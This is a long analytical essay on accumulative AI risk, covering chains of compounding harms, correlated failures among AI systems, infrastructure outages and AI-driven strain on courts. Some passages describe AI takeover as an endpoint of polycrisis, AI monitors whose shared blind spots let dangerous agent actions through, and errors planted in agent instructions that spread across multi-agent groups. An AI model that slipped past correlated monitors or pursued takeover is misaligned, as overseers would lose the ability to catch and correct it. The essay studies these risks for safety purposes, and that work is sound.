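The story illustrates Kasirzadeh's hypothesis poorly. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Both figures would be near the high end of most scenario axes. The trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, is also severe. The hypothesis doesn't require numbers this drastic, but the story gives no reason to think that milder ones would be enough.

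Grey and Segerie have adopted the distinction to subdivide their systemic risks, and they classify mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" more narrowly, for harms that build up through people's repeated interactions with AI. It notes that such harms are hard to assess because there may be no single event that clearly breaks a rule.

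"Accumulative" describes how a catastrophe develops, whatever its outcome. In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give examples of two unfamiliar combinations of development and outcome. AI systems might slowly accumulate power and then kill everyone at once, or a sudden nuclear war might leave survivors in permanent poverty.

### One chain, link by link

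A single chain of events makes the argument easier to check. Suppose AI puts many people in one country out of work, so tax revenue falls and protests begin. AI-generated rumours spread among people who already distrust the government, and criminals use AI to attack hospitals and benefit offices. Officials struggle to deal with everything at once. When a storm later knocks out the power in several cities, many residents ignore official instructions, repairs take months instead of days, and the government loses control.

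The argument depends on separate problems needing the same limited staff. Suppose an emergency agency can handle 100 incidents a week. Cyberattacks cause 40, disinformation causes 35, and unrest over lost jobs causes 40. The agency can handle any two of these, which total at most 80. All three total 115, so 15 incidents a week go unhandled, and the backlog reaches 780 after a year. A planner who studied the harms one at a time, or even in pairs, would conclude that the agency had enough staff.

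This example also shows how timing can matter even though expected losses add up. The backlog is an extra loss that occurs only when the three harms overlap.

The links have very different support:

| Link | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises unemployment, at least for some years | Economic arguments that Bales cites, partly because workers need time to learn new skills | Forecast, and economists disagree |
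| Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest and a weaker state | Historical studies of inequality and instability | Some evidence, but not from AI |
| AI-generated falsehoods deepen distrust | Ratings of potential harm in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* | Plausible, but the ratings don't measure it |
| Cyberattacks disrupt public services | WannaCry | Has happened, without AI |
| Simultaneous demands exhaust the authorities | The UK's health system during Covid | Has happened, in a pandemic |
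| Distrust slows the response to the next emergency | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the possibility | Conjecture |
| A modest shock then brings down the government | Kasirzadeh's hypothesis | Conjecture |

There is less evidence for the later links in the chain, where the harm is greatest. Even for the well-supported links, the evidence comes from events that were small or temporary. WannaCry cost the health service a tiny fraction of its annual budget, and the service survived Covid.

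The last two links depend on resilience, which is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a society's ability to withstand, recover from and adjust to shocks, and describes current efforts to build resilience against AI as "uneven and largely untested". *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adds that a society is always resilient to something in particular. If a country became better at restoring hacked hospitals but worse at countering rumours, the claim that its resilience had fallen would have no clear meaning unless the next shock were specified.

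### From a severe crisis to a permanent loss

A government could fall in this way without causing an existential catastrophe. Another would probably replace it, perhaps with help from abroad. To be existential, the damage has to spread far beyond one country and be permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the two requirements. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let $E$ be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or the lasting disempowerment of humanity. Then

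$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

where $Q$ is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. The final term covers routes that involve no such catastrophe, including some forms of gradual disempowerment.

The paper gives no estimates, but the first term depends heavily on $Q$. In a hypothetical case where the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, the first term is 0.2% if $Q$ is 99% and 2% if $Q$ is 90%. Evidence that AI harms worsen one another mostly concerns $P(C)$. It also has some relevance to $Q$, because the institutions that contain a crisis often lead the recovery, but it can't establish that recovery would be impossible.

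$Q$ is also not a good measure of safety by itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, including a 1% chance of a permanent one, so $Q$ is 90%. A new policy then reduces the total chance to 2% and the chance of a permanent catastrophe to 0.8%. Both risks are lower, but $Q$ has dropped to 60% because the policy reduced the risk of recoverable catastrophes by a much larger proportion than the risk of permanent ones.

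Each permanent outcome needs its own explanation. A chain of failures that destroyed global institutions would still need a further mechanism to kill everyone, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. An account of irrecoverable collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, even over centuries and even in a form unlike today's civilisation, not just why they would fail to recover by a certain date.

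Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to last. Covid reached the whole world and did not end civilisation. A better argument might be that earlier collapses often left unaffected neighbours to help with rebuilding, while a global collapse would leave none. Even this would make recovery slower and harder but would not rule it out.

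Bales has a more convincing account of permanence, in which society need not collapse at all. At this stage Bales drops the three starting assumptions, which limit where the story begins and not where it ends. The polycrisis can then lead to any of three outcomes:

- **Extreme concentration of power.** A few people, companies or countries gain most of the benefits of AI. Autonomous weapons and surveillance protect their position, and a divided society can't agree on measures such as breaking up monopolies.
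- **Systemic loss of control.** Competition pushes organisations to let AI make most important decisions, much as in gradual disempowerment. The AI systems pursue narrow interests or measurable targets such as GDP, and a weakened society can't coordinate to take the decisions back.
- **AI takeover.** AI systems that already hold much of the power need less capability to seize the rest. They also run less risk in trying, so a weaker appetite for power could be enough. A society in crisis is less likely to notice the danger or agree on a response.

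In all three outcomes, someone or something prevents people from recovering, which a permanent loss seems to require. Bales calls each of them speculative. The steps are also in some tension, because the polycrisis weakens governments while the first outcome needs powerful ones. Bales suggests that different states could go in different directions, or that weak states could fall to authoritarian coups and then become strong.

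The three outcomes are also the familiar extremes. This doesn't undermine the moderate reading when the extreme is the catastrophe itself, as with a permanent concentration of power. It is more of a problem for takeover, because Bales's path to takeover depends partly on an extreme concentration of power or a loss of control that has already happened. A framework with axes for power and human control would include all of these endings. Planners using it could still misjudge where to intervene, because an official trying to prevent a coup or an AI takeover would have little reason to track how many people were waiting for unemployment benefits.

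Bales also mentions in a footnote that a weakened society might be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war. AI would then have contributed to the catastrophe without directly triggering it, but the same question about recovery would arise.

### Harms that hold one another back

Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales gives several examples, mostly in footnotes. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation of AI, which would also prevent other harms. Governments that used AI well could become more capable. AI can help people detect phishing emails and disinformation. Living through a polycrisis might make everyone more wary of a takeover. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that AI forecasts could help leaders make better decisions during geopolitical or public health emergencies.

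Bales sets these effects aside because the paper is about cases where things go badly wrong, and harmful interactions presumably dominate in those cases. This is a legitimate way to describe a threat, but it means the paper can't be used to estimate how likely harmful interactions are to dominate.

In the loop described earlier, a fraction $r$ of 0.9 multiplied the initial harm by ten. If governments and companies prevented a third of the new harm on each trip around the loop, $r$ would fall to 0.6 and the total harm would be only two and a half times the initial harm. Nobody has measured either the amplification or the response for AI. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these shifting feedbacks and test them against historical data and experiments.

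People might not react to accumulating AI risks in time, although their tendency to react to visible damage is the main reason for optimism. Vredenburgh explains why in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, using banks as an example. After decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. As long as reserves stayed above a tipping point, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. The system became more fragile while it appeared to work normally. If AI risks accumulate in the same way, small accidents won't provide much warning, and governments will have to test the resilience of the whole system, as central banks now do with stress tests.

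This answers the objection only for harms that stay hidden, as dependence on AI might. Voters would notice mass unemployment and attacks on hospitals, and would probably demand action long before society collapsed, though it is less certain what they could achieve. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of a country permanently banning automation in some field because of labour unrest, which has usually caused only delays. The nearest case they found is New Jersey, where a law partly due to fears about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also point out that unrest in one country puts little pressure on another, so a ban in Europe might have no effect on AI policy in the United States or China.

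Governments may also find no obvious moment to act. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle allows each new use of AI, because each adds very little risk and brings clear benefits, but it might forbid all the uses taken together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a careful decision-maker would consider how today's choices affect later ones, because AI becomes harder to remove as society comes to depend on it. On that view, the principle would require a ban at some point. They agree with Vredenburgh that real politicians would have trouble recognising when they had reached that point.

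### Stories with many links

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could kill nearly everyone, in response to people who ask "But how?" In one, robots become popular companions, gain legal rights, join the workforce and come to outnumber human voters. Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and most people starve, although nobody intended to kill anyone. Long causal stories like this are easy to write and hard to refute. The paper presents its futures as possibilities, not forecasts, but each step sounds reasonable once the reader has accepted the previous one.

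A story with more steps is less likely to come true, however convincing the detail. If each of the seven links in the chain above had an 80% chance of following from the previous one, the whole chain would have a 21% chance of happening, and a ten-link chain would have an 11% chance. For the links that are conjecture, 80% is a high estimate.

Defenders can reply that catastrophe doesn't depend on any one chain of events. Ten independent chains with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance that at least one happens. But the chains in this literature are far from independent, because nearly all of them require society to fail to respond and then never recover. Both steps are doubtful, and if they are impossible, adding more chains that depend on them doesn't raise the risk. Scenarios of decisive takeover also require many steps, so that problem isn't unique to accumulative risk.

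Kasirzadeh responds to the related objection that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She argues that the complexity is realistic and even an advantage, because it would direct researchers towards the thresholds and warning signs they need to monitor. Her reply would be stronger if the hypothesis came with a threshold, but she leaves others to set one. The hypothesis also allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse, so without a threshold or a time limit, bad years can be taken as confirmation without good years counting as evidence against it.

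Researchers can test individual links in a proposed chain of harms even if they can't test the whole chain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes measuring narrower quantities, such as the chances that people detect a dangerous process in time, that they then stop it, and that essential services recover after a specified disruption. For example, researchers could record how long hospitals take to restore services after similar cyberattacks. If recovery took longer as hospitals adopted more AI, and researchers ruled out other explanations, that would support the claim that resilience is falling. Faster recovery would count against the claim, at least for hospitals and cyberattacks. Such records could correct claims about several links, but recovery from local incidents is a poor guide to recovery from a global collapse.

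## Correlated failures among AI systems

In the example of the emergency agency, trouble began only when cyberattacks, disinformation and unrest overlapped. Separate problems sometimes overlap by chance, but a shared component can also make them coincide. If hospitals, benefit offices and the police all rely on one AI model, a single fault can disrupt all three at the same time, even if the model is very reliable.

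### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose three AI systems fail independently, each on 1% of days. The probability that all three fail on the same day is $0.01^3$, or one in a million, which is about once every 2,700 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from events that bring down all three, such as a faulty update from a common supplier. Safety engineers call this fraction the *beta factor*. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default way to model common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. If each system fails with probability $p$ and the beta factor is $\beta$, all three fail together with a probability of roughly

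$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^3 = 0.001 + 0.0000007$$

If the systems share a tenth of their failures, they all fail together about one day in a thousand, or once every three years. This is a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, even though nine in ten failures still affect only one system.

The usual remedy is to add a backup. A fourth system would make a joint failure a hundred times rarer if it were independent, but it would barely change the odds if it had the same weakness as the others, because nearly all of the risk comes from that shared weakness.

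A framework with a single safety axis would give both sets of systems the same score, since every system works 99% of the time. An average of the systems' individual reliability can't show whether they tend to fail together.

Even checking the systems in pairs may not show how often they all fail together. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and knowing whether one has failed doesn't help predict whether either of the others has. If the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If it fails exactly when only one of the first two fails, all three never fail together. Pairwise checks can't distinguish these cases because every pair behaves the same way in both.

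*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and tests real language models. All 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. An estimate based on how pairs of models erred predicted only 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small count and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong.

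### Why organisations choose the same system

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared hiring algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement and no unexpected shock occurs. Employers who share a ranking all overlook the same good candidates, whom some employers might have noticed if they had judged separately. They found that this can happen under a wide range of standard assumptions but is not inevitable.

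Different AI systems can also share components. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often such systems fail the same individuals. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their work as supporting the idea that sharing training data or an underlying model makes this problem worse.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. Each bank may have good reasons to choose the leading supplier, but a fault at that supplier would affect them all at once. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense because it can arise without any bank making a bad choice.

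### Different companies, similar mistakes

A careful buyer might use models from rival companies, hoping that they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, which covered 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Mistakes were more similar among models from the same company, but also among accurate models from different companies.

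In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar good models are. The researchers subtracted this chance agreement and compared each of 130 models only with similarly accurate models from other developers. Even so, more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

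The pattern also appears in newer systems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with five small models that anyone can download, on the task of judging which of two responses was better. The correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide exactly, averaged 0.56 among the three leading models and 0.20 among the small ones. Adjusting for question difficulty changed little.

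It would be easy to conclude that better models are more dangerous together, but that doesn't follow. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

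Putting the averages from Hossain and colleagues' test into this formula gives the last two rows of the table, which are rough estimates.

| | Five small models | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 34% | 8% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Chance that two models are both wrong | About 16% | About 5% |
| Chance that a second model is wrong when the first is | About 47% | About 60% |

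Leading models are wrong on the same question much less often than weaker models, because they make fewer mistakes overall. But when one of them is wrong, another is less likely to catch the mistake. Better models make society safer if people keep their other checks, but people could lose more safety than they gain if they treat agreement between two good models as proof and dismiss the human reviewers.

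Using another company's model to check an AI system's work helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models on claims known to be true or false, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

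Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate. With $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

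*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

### Are newer models more alike?

Most of these studies compare strong models with weak ones rather than following models over time. The evidence on change over time is more mixed.

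*The One-Word Census* (2026) studied one-word answers to open questions, such as naming a colour. Across 58 models from six major providers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers, but the trend was weak and some newer models departed from it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found almost the opposite for longer responses when they compared releases from 2024 to 2026 on 25 features, including vocabulary and layout. Models became more repetitive, but different models became less alike on most of the features that changed significantly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, add that much of the similarity other researchers measured arises because the models answered the same question, though some remains after allowing for that.

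Similar mistakes matter more for safety than similar prose. Two models could word the same wrong diagnosis quite differently, and either version could lead to a sick patient being sent home. There is fairly strong evidence that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more accurate, at least on questions with a fixed set of answers. Nobody has established why this happens or whether the trend will continue.

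People make correlated mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test cases and found 429 in which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs had calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points.

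Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, this removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those they shared. Average failures dropped from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times.

On some tasks, AI systems' errors may be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three ministries that each consulted a different model would have received nearly the same opinion. An axis for how widely AI ownership is spread would miss this correlation, because the three companies were competitors.

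### When agreement turns harmful

Correlated behaviour is sometimes useful, as when every driver brakes at a red light. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to show how the same behaviour can help or harm.

Researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining deviations were more strongly correlated among more capable models. Averaging over many traders normally cancels such deviations, but here it could remove only about half of the variation, however many traders took part.

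The market mixed AI traders with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI traders received accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the AI traders' share of the market grew. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, prices became less accurate as the share of AI traders grew. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times what random trading alone produced.

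The harm is an interaction effect that requires both AI traders and false commentary. Random traders don't read commentary, so false commentary has no effect in a market without AI, and AI traders improve the market when the commentary is neutral. A planner who scored AI adoption and disinformation on separate axes, and considered the effect of each alone, would find nothing alarming.

The experiment was an extreme test, though, because the comments were unanimous and continuous, and they told the traders to act on the lower value. The simulation also lacked the well-informed investors who, in real markets, would profit by trading against the mistake.

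### Errors that spread from agent to agent

AI systems can also fail together because one passes its mistake to the next. Companies increasingly divide work among several *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One might gather facts, another write a report and a third review it.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building groups of AI agents by planting a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents came to accept it. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, including in some groups with agents assigned to review the work.

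Repetition helps explain this. Suppose an agent has an independent 30% chance of accepting a claim each time a colleague reports it. If three colleagues report it, the agent's chance of accepting it rises to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. The reports look like three pieces of evidence, although they all come from one mistake.

Planting the error in an agent's instructions probably made it spread more easily, because developers train agents to follow instructions. The result shows how far an error can spread once it takes hold, but not how often ordinary errors take hold.

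*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists monoculture as a risk factor because agents that share a model have the same blind spots and are less able to correct one another. Agents also tend to lose track of the overall objective, so a mistake can pass through the whole group without anyone checking the result against what the user wanted.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to errors and uses the results to predict how strongly errors will spread through a particular arrangement of agents. A company designing a multi-agent system could use such a test to decide where to put an independent check.

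### Three outages

Large failures of shared technology have already happened, although none of the best-known examples began with an AI model making a bad decision.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting properly. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some broadcasters went off the air. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows software was running again by 25 July.

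Those 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike was far from a monopoly, so a framework with an axis for market concentration would probably have placed the security industry somewhere in the middle. The damage was great because the affected computers belonged to organisations that many other people depended on.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted Snapchat, Signal, several British banks and many other services. Amazon traced it to the automated system that maintains the internet addresses of one of its databases. Amazon ran several independent copies of a program that updated these addresses. This redundancy was meant to prevent failures, but it helped cause this one when two copies interfered with each other and left an address blank. The database recovered in about three hours, but knock-on problems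 lasted most of the day. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million.

An outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A database change had doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning system that detects automated traffic. The file exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's software, which then crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were back to normal within six. A business that kept one chatbot as a backup for the other could have lost both, because the two AI companies both used Cloudflare for something unrelated to AI.

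### The case for sharing

Shared systems have advantages. A supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once and can usually afford better security than a hospital that runs its own software. CrowdStrike's customers bought its software for protection against attacks, and the outage figures don't count the attacks it prevented.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a year. Together they should expect ten outages a year. If they all move to a shared system with a 0.1% chance of failing, the expected number drops to one a year, but the outages hit all 1,000 hospitals at once, on average once in a thousand years. Sharing is worse only if each hospital's outage does more than ten times as much harm when every other hospital has one too. That seems unlikely for a booking system but quite possible for intensive care, where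 patients would normally be moved to a hospital that was still working.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. (Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on its costs.) They mostly discuss hiring, where people fear that one algorithm could shut a candidate out of every job. Kim and colleagues found some support for that fear in a simulation. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random.

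Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting an interview is different from getting a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct. They accept that diverse algorithms bring more information to a decision, though one algorithm that combined them all could do at least as well. It is unclear whether anyone could build it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

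These are good arguments about hiring, but they don't apply to infrastructure. A job that one candidate loses goes to another, whereas nobody else receives the electricity lost when a shared fault shuts down several power grids.

Suppliers can also keep most of the benefits of sharing while reducing the risk. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. A faulty update should then crash thousands of machines instead of millions, and the remaining customers still get the fix soon.

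### From an outage to a catastrophe

All three outages ended within hours or days. Everyone could see that something had broken, the supplier soon found the cause, and many organisations could carry on without the system for a while. Family doctors in England, for example, used paper records and handwritten prescriptions during the CrowdStrike outage. A correlated failure could be much worse only if some of these conditions were missing.

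Manual fallback is the easiest kind of fallback to lose. A doctor who has always worked with an AI system may have no practice working without it, and a hospital that has cut its staff may have too few people to try. GO-Science expects workers' skills to decay even in its most favourable scenario. An outage of a few days could then kill people, though people would still have strong reasons to repair the system and would probably know how.

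Several shocks could also happen together. If a major outage and a major natural disaster each had a one in 500 chance of starting in any given week, and were unrelated, they would start in the same week about once in 4,800 years. But a hostile state could make shocks coincide by waiting for an outage before attacking, or by causing the outage itself. The calculation also assumes that the repair teams don't need the system that has failed.

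A shared error that nobody notices could last far longer than a blackout. CrowdStrike found its mistake within 78 minutes because the crashed computers were hard to overlook. A model that gives plausible wrong answers keeps running, and the harm grows until somebody checks the answers.

CrowdStrike found its mistake within 78 minutes because crashed computers are easy to notice. An AI model that gives plausible wrong answers keeps running, and the harm grows until somebody checks the answers.

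*Confident and Wrong* (2026) studied coding agents that submitted faulty repairs without any sign of trouble. When one model attempted the same task five times, its wrong repairs were nearly identical, so repeating the work didn't expose the mistake. Different models also tended to fail silently on the same tasks, usually where the obvious reading of the problem suggested the wrong cause. But sixteen tasks misled only one model, so a second model would have caught some of the errors.

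Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers look the same as agreement on the true one. The test therefore finds shared errors more easily when models contradict themselves than when they are consistently wrong.

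Even an unnoticed error is not permanent by itself, because people can correct it once they discover it, unless someone or something stops them. Correlated failure therefore seems more likely to contribute to another pathway than to cause an existential catastrophe alone. It could be the shock that brings down an already fragile society in Kasirzadeh's account, or disable the defences against an AI takeover.

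The second possibility matters because developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI. Goel and colleagues point out that people may rely more on these automated checks as models' mistakes become harder for people to find, while the checkers' mistakes become more alike. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt a million dangerous actions, and each of its three AI monitors misses 1% of them. If the monitors err independently, about one action gets past all three. If a tenth of each monitor's misses are actions that the other two also miss, about 1,000 do. The company could tell which case it faces only by testing all three monitors on the same actions.

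## Institutional erosion in the record of AI use

A company that tests its AI monitors needs staff who understand the results and managers willing to act on them. Society similarly relies on courts, regulators, universities and scientific publishers to collect evidence, settle disputes and catch mistakes, including mistakes about AI. Ordinary use of AI might gradually leave these institutions unable to do that work.

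### What an institution has to do

A working institution gathers information, makes decisions, lets people contest them and corrects its mistakes. In a court, AI could weaken each of these functions in a different way.

| Function | What a court does | How ordinary AI use could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Judges read filings and hear evidence | More filings arrive than judges can read, and some contain convincing fabrications |
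| Deciding | A judge applies the law to the facts | The judge relies on AI summaries and gradually loses the expertise to question them |
| Being contestable | The losing side can challenge the judge's reasons | The real reasons lie inside a system that nobody can question |
| Correcting mistakes | A higher court overturns bad rulings | The higher court has no time to look, or relies on the same AI |

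Too many submissions can overwhelm an institution even if nobody in it makes a mistake. AI has made it easy to write a lawsuit or a scientific paper, but a person still needs hours to read one properly. Delegating work to AI damages institutions more slowly. Junior lawyers learn the law partly by looking up cases, so a firm that leaves this to AI may have fewer senior lawyers in ten years who can spot a wrong answer. Trust in evidence can also fall, because once fakes are common, people have to check genuine documents too or stop believing them.

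An institution can be busy without eroding. An institution under *strain* still does its job but needs more resources to do it, while *erosion* means that it does the job worse and doesn't recover. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the institution adapted, what resources that took, and whether AI caused the problem.

### The case that AI destroys institutions

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026), by two law professors at Boston University, is the most forceful statement of the worry that AI erodes institutions. Hartzog and Silbey define an institution as the shared norms and values behind a field such as medicine, while a hospital is an organisation that puts them into practice. In their view, people learn the norms by working with one another, and the institution adapts because they argue, so AI could damage the courts even if it wrote good rulings.

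Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes institutions in several ways. People who hand over skilled work to AI lose their expertise. Automated decisions remove chances for someone to stop, object or change course. People who deal with machines instead of colleagues lose the sense of shared purpose that holds an institution together. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", even when organisations use them well.

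The paper argues from social theory and from how AI systems work, and it measures none of these effects. It says that deploying AI gives an institution "a half-life", but it doesn't estimate how long that is.

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson have proposed that AI could make bureaucracies more transparent if people stay accountable, staff can verify that the systems work, and offices use AI only where it doesn't damage their legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards tend to give way under pressure to save money or finish quickly.

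Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. He makes this objection in the abstract of his response, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time. Without imperfect advice from AI, someone who can't afford a lawyer would often get no advice.

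Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work. He considers Perlman's question somewhat beside the point because Hartzog and Silbey care more about norms than output. But he adds that public trust in institutions and respect for their rules and hierarchies were falling long before chatbots, and he sees AI as speeding up that decline. This makes it hard to blame AI for any particular decline without knowing the earlier trend, which a few institutions have good enough records to show.

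### More lawsuits for the same judges

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those filed by prisoners. People represented themselves in roughly 11% of cases for about two decades, but in 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings, reports a nearly identical rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, even after adjusting for earlier trends. Both analyses cover the same courts in overlapping years, so the second is more a check on the method than new evidence.

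Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in self-representation, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, which left no similar courts without AI for comparison. But the circumstantial evidence is good. Self-representation grew in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a well-organised account of events. It hardly grew in patent or securities fraud cases, which require sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the share flagged was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

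Some of the growth may have other causes. Self-represented cases in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year, and nearly all of the increase came from petitions asking judges to make the US immigration agency act. Problems with immigration applications could have prompted those petitions, and AI may only have made them easier to write.

The extra work is easier to establish. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that takes up the court's time. Shah and Levy contrast the courts with *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that temporarily shut down in 2023 after submissions reached five times their usual number. Unlike a magazine, which can close for a while or hire more editors,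 federal courts can't simply refuse cases, and only Congress can add judges.

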